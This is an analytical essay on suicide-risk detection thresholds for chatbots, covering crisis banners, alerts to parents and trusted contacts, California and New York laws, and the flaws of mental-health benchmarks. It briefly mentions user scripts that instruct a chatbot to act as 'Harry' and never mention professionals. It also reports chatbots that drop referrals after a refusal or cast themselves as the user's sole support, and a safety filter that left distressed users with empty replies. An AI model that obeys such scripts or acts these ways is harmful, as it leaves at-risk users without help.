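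### Several thresholds for one detector

Each action has its own costs, so one detector needs several thresholds. The ratios below are illustrative, and reasonable people would choose others:

| Action | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gentle question from the chatbot | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Helpline banner | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Review by a staff member | 100 | 1% |
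| Notice to a relative or friend | 20 | 5% |
| Call to emergency services | 2 | 33% |

Suppose a calibrated detector gives the widow's message about being with Tom again a probability of 3%. Under these thresholds, the chatbot would ask her what she means, the app would show a banner and a reviewer would read the conversation, but nobody would contact her sister. The probability falls if she replies that she expects to meet Tom in heaven one day, but if she says she can't face another week, it rises and contacting her sister may be justified.

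The probability also has to refer to the event that the response is meant to address. A banner can help anyone with suicidal thoughts, but an ambulance makes sense only if the person may act very soon. Interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside says a chatbot should first work out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. If the person plans to act today, she would have it offer a direct connection to 988 and help with the next ten minutes. A user who has calmly described passive ideation for years could have a 95% probability of suicidal thoughts, but a probability of acting soon that is far below the threshold for an emergency call.

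### Banners, teen alerts and trusted contacts

Anthropic's banner is an example of an action that has a low threshold and does little harm when it is unneeded. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it does not reappear for about two hours. It offers helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. Neither service receives the conversation, and using them or not has no consequences for the user's account. Anthropic says it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. The two-hour gap helps limit the harm of false alarms, since a fifth unneeded banner in one evening would probably annoy a user more than the first.

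Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also covers users who ask how to help someone else in distress, so the user whose sister doesn't want to be alive any more should see it. This is sensible because helplines also advise worried relatives.

OpenAI's alerts for teenagers are more intrusive. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager must first link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. If automated systems then detect possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and considers that better than staying silent.

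Speed may be a weakness of the parental alerts. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at launch that they were expected to reach parents hours after the conversation. OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. A month earlier, it had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

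In May 2026, OpenAI extended alerts to adults through Trusted Contact, a feature that can notify a person the user has named in advance. The feature becomes active only if the contact accepts an invitation within a week. When ChatGPT warns a user that it may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to approve a notice, and they aim to finish within an hour. The notice includes only the general reason for the alert, a request to check in and a link to advice on sensitive conversations.

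Several of these steps make a false alarm less harmful. The user has chosen the contact and agreed to the arrangement in advance, and the notice reveals little. But the user is warned before any human review, so she can receive a warning even when reviewers later reject the flag. A novelist who is told that ChatGPT may message her brother might stop sharing her darker chapters with it. The threshold for the automated flag therefore needs to account for the harm of the warning as well as the reviewers' time.

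The feature can help only people who have set it up. When NPR asked how many had, OpenAI said there was "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account was not told about it. When asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested that it belonged to another app, and OpenAI said the feature did not yet work with voice. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer to offer it to all users before any emergency.

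People with experience of suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar in focus groups that Whiteside and her colleagues ran, saying it would help to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts that it will reach people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. If she is right, the users who most need a contact will be among the least likely to name one, and changing the threshold cannot correct for that.

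### What false alarms cost

There is little direct evidence on the effects of needless hotline messages. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user complained that hotline prompts made their distress and anger worse when they were writing about their own life and not asking for help. The user wanted softer replies and a way to turn the prompts off. This is one person's account, and people who found the prompts useful or ignored them have little reason to post about them.

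Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that directing users to the 988 crisis line at the first mention of distress can cause shame, deepen hopelessness, and frustrate people who already know the number. They also warn that users could lose support if chatbots became too cautious. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide, though the study could not show what would have happened without it.

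The most serious harm from a false alarm may be a later miss. A user who gets a hotline number after venting about work may stay silent when they are in real danger. Suppose a needless banner does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, but one needless banner in 500 leads to a later miss. That raises the average harm of a false alarm from 1 to 3, and the threshold for showing the banner rises from about 0.1% to 0.3%. Nobody appears to have measured how often false alarms from chatbots lead to later misses.

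Research on therapy suggests that fear of the consequences keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they had feared practical consequences, above all being forced into hospital. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or the therapist explained what would trigger it. Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalized against their will, and most described a loss of trust, including an unwillingness to disclose suicidal feelings again. Both groups had reasons to be wary, so the percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general.

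Miers and Yeh note that fear of the police also deters some people from calling 988, even though the line treats police involvement as a last resort. They think people speak candidly to chatbots partly because the companies have generally not contacted the police. If they are right, each police visit may also keep users who only read about it from speaking candidly.

The best available counts of false alarms come from monitoring software, which many American schools use to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. The Associated Press (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the program Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 alerts came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, the same program raised nearly 500 alerts in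 four years, and 72 of them led to an involuntary psychiatric examination or hospital stay.

These figures cover all kinds of alert, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for suicide risk. If about one alert in three deserves attention, reading them is a good use of a counsellor's time. Sending the police in response to the same alert is much harder to justify. *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* (Barry, 2024), a *New York Times* article, describes two such police visits. In Missouri, an alert brought an officer to the home of a 16-year-old who had already harmed herself, and she reached hospital in time. In Connecticut, police woke a 17-year-old at night over a poem she had written years before.

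No one can reliably say which outcome is more common. Ayer and colleagues (2023) reviewed such programs for the research organisation RAND and found hardly any evidence on how accurate they are or whether they prevent suicides. Schools can count the alerts they receive but usually do not learn about the pupils the software missed.

### Whether asking does harm

A low threshold for gently asking about suicide makes sense only if asking does not give people the idea. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* with 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State. The pupils took two surveys, two days apart. Only half of them were asked about suicide in the first survey, but all of them were asked in the second. Of the pupils who had already been asked, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared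 with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pupils who had already been asked were no more distressed than the others, and those with depression seemed slightly less distressed than depressed pupils who had not been asked.

Crawford, Thana and colleagues (2011) found much the same among 443 adults with signs of depression at general practices in London. Two weeks after being screened for suicidal thoughts, patients were no more likely than unscreened patients to feel that life was not worth living. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide.

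This is good evidence that a direct question is safe, though it comes from surveys and clinics, not chatbots. Participants also knew that someone was asking about their mental health. An office worker who wanted help with an email may find the question irritating or intrusive, and a widow who hears it every evening may stop talking about Tom. These harms are real but far smaller than the one people tend to fear.

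### What misses cost

Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. NPR obtained nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations. Her parents had noticed her anxiety and poor sleep but blamed her job search. They learned about Harry months after she died, when her best friend asked to see her laptop. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people.

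ChatGPT had already suggested 988 to Rottenberg, so a lower threshold for a hotline message would have changed little. It is not known whether she contacted 988. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Trusted Contact did not exist at the time, and it would have helped only if Rottenberg had named someone. Some users also try to block referrals. Whiteside reports that suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry and never to mention professionals.

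Lawsuits describe other deaths. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. No court has resolved these claims. Individual cases show how terrible a miss can be, but not how often misses happen or how many deaths a given action would prevent.

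The rule depends on the second number, which may be modest for hotline messages. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that only a minority of people call a crisis line when they see its number while searching online about suicide. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, and willingness to get help is usually lowest among those whose symptoms are worst. But Whiteside and other specialists have told chatbot companies that most suicidal crises are brief, so even an action that only gets someone through the next hour could be worth a lot.

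### What chatbots do when users decline help

Many people will turn down a referral, so the chatbot's next reply matters. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with a statement of passive ideation, active ideation or intent, adapted from the Columbia scale. The simulated user declined outside help for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

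Every chatbot passed the first test. A referral came in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, whatever the severity. After that, they differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. The results for five of the chatbots show that persistence and concern for safety are separate:

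| Chatbot | Urged outside help after a refusal | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 22.7% |

*(Shares of the chatbot's replies in each phase.)*

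Gemini repeated the referral without checking on the user, while Claude did the reverse. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what kept the user from accepting it, although programmes that train laypeople in suicide prevention treat that question as a central step. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what that training teaches.

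The chatbots were more persistent in more severe cases. They persisted through an average of 3.0 refusals after passive ideation and 4.3 after a statement of intent. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 40% of conversations that began with passive ideation and 68% of those that began with intent. But persistence depended far more on which chatbot a person used than on what the person had said. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one was less persistent.

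Nobody has tested which approach leads people to accept help, so Nepal and colleagues do not claim that more persistence is better. All their simulated users were suicidal, so the study could not measure the harm of persisting with someone who was not. A widow who has explained twice that she only misses her husband would reasonably resent a third referral. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the banners and extra instructions that a company's app may add, so actual users may see something different.

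### How many cases reviewers can read

Staff can read only so many conversations, and this can push a threshold above the one the cost rule gives. Suppose that each review takes ten minutes and a company's team can manage 900 a day. A calibrated detector produces these invented daily totals:

| Threshold for review | Cases to review | Real crises among them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5,000 | 250 |
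| 5% | 1,500 | 190 |
| 10% | 900 | 150 |

If a 1% chance of crisis justifies a review, the team should read 5,000 cases a day. Since it can read only 900, it has to use a threshold of 10%, and 100 real crises a day go unread. Keeping the 1% threshold would not fix this, because the queue would grow by 4,100 cases a day, and reviewers working through it in order would soon be reading messages from people who had needed help a week earlier. A team that promises to respond within an hour therefore has to limit how many cases it flags.

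The table also shows how many more crises a company could find by hiring more reviewers. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% adds 600 reviews and finds 40 more crises, which is one for every 15 reviews, or two and a half hours of work. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds 3,500 reviews and finds 60 more, or one for almost ten hours of work. A company can decide whether that is worth paying for, but it should then describe its threshold as a staffing decision. The team behind Ash made this kind of decision when it raised the number of positive runs needed for a review.

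A better detector or a quick question from the chatbot can reduce reviewers' workload without raising the threshold. Even with enough reviewers, each review intrudes on the user's privacy, because a stranger reads what the user may have told nobody else.

### What California and New York require

Legislators have begun to set rules for these decisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A company may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring a user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the company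 must publish details of it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

A second law, SB 1119, amended SB 243 in September 2026. It did not change the duty to refer users to crisis services, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The amendment removed SB 243's rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and separate protections for children will apply from July 2027. The new law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

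Adam's Law has two thresholds. A company's protocol must include a clear referral to a crisis service for children. If the company determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must connect the child directly to 988 or a similar line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or do both. It can notify a parent only if this does not put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child that it is doing so. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone.

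Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill's final text instead lets companies respond to such a threat by connecting the user to a crisis line. They must try to notify a parent if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. An earlier draft was closer to Lecher's description. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), which analyzed the July version of the bill, described notices to parents within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a "substantial risk" of any harm the bill covered. Those harms included severe emotional harm and financial harm, so parents would have received far more notices and probably far more false alarms.

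New York's shorter law, Section 1701 of its General Business Law, requires companies that offer AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm, and to refer users who express them to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It defines AI companions more narrowly than California does, as systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters (full text in AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

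Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that New York's law does not define an "expression" of self-harm and explains little about what is reasonable. California's wording raises similar questions. Neither law makes clear whether the widow has expressed suicidal ideation by writing that she wants to be with Tom, or whether a footballer has by mentioning a crisis at nineteen, so a cautious company would refer both to crisis services.

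New York may go further for minors. In June 2026, its legislature passed a bill that Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) called one of the country's strictest on chatbots that discuss mental health with children. The bill then went to the governor. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes it as law and says companies cannot use their terms of service to escape liability under it.

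### Liability and over-flagging

Under these laws, a company risks a penalty for a missed crisis but rarely for a needless referral. If legal costs double the company's cost of a miss, then under the cost rule the threshold for showing a banner falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the threshold for notifying a relative from about 5% to about 2.5%. More people who are merely sad will then get a crisis response, even though the detector and the users are the same.

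Miers and Yeh expect companies to go further, by directing users to 988 when they haven't mentioned suicide or by ending conversations. They also think liability will discourage companies from improving detection. They expect users to move to services with less oversight, as they say happened when social media companies restricted talk of suicide. They propose considering a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

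However, they overstate California's law when they write that any conversation later linked to harm will create liability. SB 243 allows a claim only for an injury caused by a violation, and a company that maintains a proper protocol and makes the referrals does not violate the law just because a user dies. The negligence suits against OpenAI are a broader threat and do not depend on SB 243.

The audit by Nepal and colleagues gives this prediction mixed support. California's duty to refer took effect in January 2026, and by September every chatbot in the study responded to suicidal thoughts with a referral. But the newer versions repeated the referral less often than the older ones, which one would not expect if fear of lawsuits were making chatbots promote hotlines more and more. The study tested only suicidal users, so it doesn't show whether people who are just sad now get more referrals.

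The argument for strict duties is that companies could set their thresholds too high without them. A needless banner annoys a customer, while a miss may cost the company nothing if nobody finds out about it. Frances accuses OpenAI of making engagement nearly its only priority and argues that a safer ChatGPT would be less attractive and less profitable. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Adam Raine's parents said that companies had released companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections". A liability shield would remove one of the few reasons a company has to count misses as costly.

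Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but the committee's analysis of the July draft lists a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce that opposed the bill unless legislators made it less burdensome. The final law addresses part of Miers and Yeh's objection by requiring only a referral when the evidence is weak, and more only when a threat is credible and imminent. It also bars companies from notifying a parent if that would endanger the child.

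From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. These counts can't settle the dispute over thresholds on their own, because they mix real crises with false alarms and leave out misses. A company that doubled its referrals might have found twice as many people in danger or interrupted twice as many who were not, such as people writing fiction. To tell the difference, the state would also need to know how many referrals clinicians judged to be warranted, and how many crises they found in a sample of conversations that had no referral.

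## What existing test sets measure and leave out

California's yearly counts will not show which referrals users needed, but in a test set someone has already labeled which cases are crises. A developer can run a chatbot or a detector on those cases and count its errors. The error count is a poor measure of false alarms if the set has few non-crises, if the non-crises look nothing like crises, or if the scoring does not penalize needless alarms. Wrong labels also distort the count because they turn correct answers into errors.

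### Labels borrowed from forums

Researchers trained many earlier classifiers on Reddit posts, labeling posts from a suicide forum as crises and a similar number from other forums as non-crises. This gave them thousands of labels without anyone reading the posts. The Reddit test set that Song and colleagues used was built the same way. Most posts on its teenagers' forum presumably sound nothing like those on a suicide forum, so BERT's low false-alarm rate there is weak evidence of how it would classify the widow.

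Equal class sizes also make the results look better than they would in real use. About 98% of BERT's flags in this balanced test were correct, but at a prevalence of 0.05%, only 2.4% would be correct with the same error rates.

The error rates would probably rise too. BERT missed a larger share of the indirect posts, and the classifiers that Pall and Yadav tested did much worse on text unlike their training data.

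Public datasets often have poor labels. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues merged 12 collections of mental-health messages, some of them from support forums. Only about 0.5% of the 239,606 messages came with labels such as "self-harm". The team read a random sample of the labelled messages, found that the labels were often wrong, and discarded them all.

Reddit posts are much harder to classify when experts have judged them individually. Xiong and colleagues tested LLMs on Reddit posts that experts had graded on five levels based on the Columbia scale. Six general-purpose models had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.82 at separating posts with some suicide risk from posts with none. BERT's results on the forum labels work out to an F1 of about 0.97, but BERT had trained on similar posts, which may explain part of the gap.

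### Tests in which every user is in danger

Newer tests often grade a chatbot's replies to someone in a crisis. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in settings ranging from suicide planning to grief. Each conversation has its own checklist. An LLM drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items, added 1,731 of their own, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges decide by majority which items the chatbot's final reply satisfies, and the score is those items' share of the total weight.

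The median of 25 models scored 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Results varied greatly between types of item:

| What the reply should do | Median | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid shaming or talking down to the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
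| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row partly reflects Rein and colleagues' drafting instructions, which required a disclaimer item in every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model satisfied every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item on pointing to help. The researchers read 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that 94.5% still suggested some route to a human being. Most of the missed items concerned a more specific service or safety step. The other 5.5% of conversations offered no route, which would be about 2% of all the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis.

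The judges grade only the last reply. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in that sample, the model had suggested help earlier but not in the last reply. A chatbot can therefore score higher by repeating a phone number the user already has, although Nepal and colleagues could not say whether repeating it leads anyone to accept help.

Nearly all the longer conversations have exactly three user messages, so they cannot test the failures OpenAI has described in conversations with many messages. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke one model into bad behaviour. The testers succeeded in 18, but the set includes no ordinary conversations for comparison.

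*DistressBench* can show when a chatbot misses a crisis, but not when it mistakes ordinary sadness for one. Of its 718 checklists, 717 include recognising distress and 714 include pointing the user to help, so a model would not lose marks for giving everyone the same list of helplines, whether or not they needed it. Even the 21 conversations about grief and loss concern suicide or self-harm, which leaves the set with no examples of ordinary grief. About a quarter of the conversations are "borderline", with vaguer signs of trouble, but models scored almost the same on these (71.6%) as on the explicit ones (70.7%).

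Long replies also tend to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, while the median for all the models was 320. After a statistical adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think this adjustment is probably too harsh, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. But the test includes no users who are only sad, and they may find 747 words of advice and disclaimers hard to take.

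Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that satisfied an item they had missed, and asked which was the better message to send. When the missed item concerned pointing to help, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended the omission. These explanations may have been excuses for a mistake, or they may have reflected a judgment that the user did not need that resource. The researchers leave open whether the models or the clinicians were right.

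OpenAI also chose hard cases for an evaluation it published in October 2025, using more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm that were likely to produce bad replies. An updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. These results suggest that the update improved replies to the kinds of conversation that used to go wrong. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the results do not show that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of suicidal users.

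System cards, the safety test reports that companies publish with new models, contain similar scores. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, the test conversations represent challenging examples from real use. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 90.9% in the self-harm intent category, up from 89.3% for the October version of GPT-5 Instant. In the mental-health category, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, the score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. According to an earlier OpenAI card, these scores are the share of replies that contain nothing the company's policies prohibit. An unneeded helpline number is presumably not prohibited, so a reply that gives one to someone who is only sad would pass.

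### Tests that include people who are not in danger

VERA-MH checks for false alarms. To validate it, Bentley and colleagues had three LLMs play each of its ten invented users, for a total of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

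The rating scale says that missing a sign of suicide risk has "high potential for harm", while flagging risk where there is none is "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. That ranking is reasonable for a single conversation, but it does not account for how false alarms could outnumber missed crises many times over in real use. After a false alarm, the other four ratings automatically become "not relevant", so a chatbot that then lectures the user and lists five helplines may be rated no worse than one that asks a single gentle question.

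The set also has too few non-crisis conversations to measure a false-alarm rate. Clinicians judged the user to be at no risk in 13.9% of their ratings, which corresponds to about 13 of the 90 conversations. Even if a chatbot raised no false alarms in 13 such conversations, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 25%.

The validation is more informative about how chatbots handle risk. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found that the chatbots failed to ask properly about suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and gave no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service in 12%. Asking would also help most with an ambiguous message like the widow's, so failing to ask matters for false alarms as well as missed crises.

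Clinicians found the content of the simulated users' messages mostly realistic, but they gave the style a median score of only 3 out of 5, and some noted repetition. Each LLM also had instructions on how openly its character should disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. A good result may therefore not show how a chatbot would respond to someone who hides suicidal thoughts.

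*Between Help and Harm* has many more non-crises. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues drew 2,044 messages from their merged collection, and 1,231 of them (60.2%) are labeled "no crisis". All the messages come from mental health datasets, so the people who wrote the "no crisis" messages were probably often anxious, lonely or depressed. That makes these messages more useful than posts from a forum for teenagers for testing whether a system mistakes ordinary distress for a crisis. Suicidal thoughts appear in 18.6% of the 2,044 messages, about 370 times the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, although the researchers say the mixture mirrors how common crises are in real life.

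On a separate sample of 206 messages, the researchers measured how often raters confused the labels. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" 49.6% of the time, and for risky behaviour the rate was 35.6%. Confusion between the other categories was rare, so the experts seldom disagreed about whether a message was suicidal or harmless. GPT-4o-mini also confused these two categories with "no crisis". Measured against the experts' labels, its confusion rates were 42.4% for an anxiety crisis and 52.1% for risky behaviour.

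GPT-4o-mini then labelled the whole test set. Its labels had matched the experts' on an average of 73.6% of the sample messages, so a model that perfectly reproduced one expert's judgement would probably be marked wrong on about a quarter of the messages when scored on this test set.

In *TrustMH-Bench*, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on this data, whose answer key consists of GPT-4o-mini's own labels. GPT-4o-mini came first with an average F1 of 0.94, far ahead of the newer GPT-5.1 at 0.70. They present GPT-4o-mini as the most accurate model, but its score mainly shows that it agreed with its earlier labels.

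Xiong and colleagues also found that most models often labelled violent thoughts as "no crisis". Simpsybot, a specialised mental-health model, had an F1 of zero for that category. But only 21 messages in the original set concern violent thoughts, so a few disputed labels could change the result considerably. The table of F1 scores covers the six types of crisis but not the "no crisis" class, and the only errors they discuss are missed crises and underestimated severity.

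The best evidence of restraint comes from another part of *Between Help and Harm*, where GPT-4o-mini graded chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. A reply to a "no crisis" message gets 1 if it wrongly assumes a crisis and frightens the user, and 5 if it suits the user's needs without overreacting. All five chatbots averaged between 4.94 and 4.97 on these messages, but they were less dependable in real crises. The share of replies to suicidal users that got a 1 ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5-nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast, which also got a 1 for 17.5% of its replies to messages about self-harm.

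The averages near 5 are encouraging, but the intermediate grades reflect how relevant, clear and useful a reply is. A kind, helpful answer to the office worker that ended with an unneeded hotline number might still get a 4. The researchers also sent each message with no earlier conversation and no instructions from a company's app, so the scores do not cover crisis banners or notes about what a user said in the past.

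Xiong and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their averages imply that they used 500 of the messages, 95 of them non-crises. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.96 on the non-crises, while six models built or adapted for health and mental-health use averaged 4.2 to 4.7. The table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 4.0, but these entries duplicate the two models' anxiety scores, and their overall averages imply about 4.9. The specialised models may have scored lower because they overreacted or because their replies were less useful.

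### Refusals and false alarms

Companies more often publish a refusal rate, which is easy to mistake for a false-alarm rate. In an Anthropic test that used single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the messages that involved clear risk. It refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research.

Refusing a request is different from raising a false alarm. If an office worker asks for help with an email and Claude writes it but adds a suicide hotline number, Claude has raised a false alarm without refusing anything. If Claude declines to write a novelist's scene about suicide because of the subject, it has refused without treating the novelist as suicidal.

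The 98.6% measures good replies and the 0.075% measures refusals, so they are not a detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. People asking about prevention research are also not a sample of Claude's ordinary users. Putting the two percentages into Bayes' rule with OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.05% would therefore give a meaningless precision of 40%.

Anthropic's longer test conversations come closer to measuring restraint, because they check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing". Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of them, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. But the score combines several kinds of failure, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4.5 did too much or too little in the other 14%.

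In another test, Claude continued real conversations that an older version had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, which is evidence that it can recover from a bad start. But Anthropic chose conversations in which users had mentioned mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, so these conversations do not represent everyday complaints.

The companies' 2026 reports also emphasise refusals. In its June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low refusal rates for harmless requests, including those about user wellbeing, but also some worse replies in discussions of suicide and self-harm. It says changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these problems. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests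 more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. These improvements help people who want information, but a model could refuse fewer harmless requests and still offer just as many unneeded helplines.

A chatbot that rarely refuses harmless requests may still fail to answer someone in distress. Rein and colleagues found that Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts at *DistressBench*, which they attribute to a safety filter. The replies were empty in 34.2% of attempts where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given each empty reply full marks. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

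### What clinicians agree on in a reply

Grading replies also requires a standard for a good reply, and clinicians do not fully agree on one. When OpenAI asked experts whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. If two experts each approved half of the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

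In *Between Help and Harm*, two experts' grades were within one point of each other for 95.3% of replies but identical for only 60%. When they differed, the same expert was usually more generous. The VERA-MH clinicians agreed well overall, with a score of 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

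*DistressBench* helps explain why results vary so much. Its clinicians agreed on individual checklist items with a kappa of 0.64. They agreed most on whether a reply contained something visible, such as a helpline number or a disclaimer, and least on whether it had recognised the user's distress. Some may have wanted the chatbot to name the distress, while others may have accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it.

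The same clinicians also said whether they would send each reply to the user. Their agreement on this was barely better than chance (kappa about 0.05). Clinicians' own checklist scores were only a little higher for the replies they would send (66.5% of items met) than for those they would not (58.2%). A high *DistressBench* score therefore shows that a reply meets the checklist criteria, but it is much weaker evidence that clinicians would want a person in crisis to receive it.

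### How a chatbot that always raises the alarm would score

To see which tests can support a claim of restraint, imagine a chatbot that answers every message well but always adds a question about suicide and a helpline number. It would do this for the widow and the office worker, and for someone who wanted a pancake recipe. Going by the published scoring rules, the habit should affect its results as follows:

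| Test | Non-crises in the test | Likely effect of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| *DistressBench* | None | A higher score |
| VERA-MH validation | About one in seven | Minor faults on non-crises, fewer serious faults on crises |
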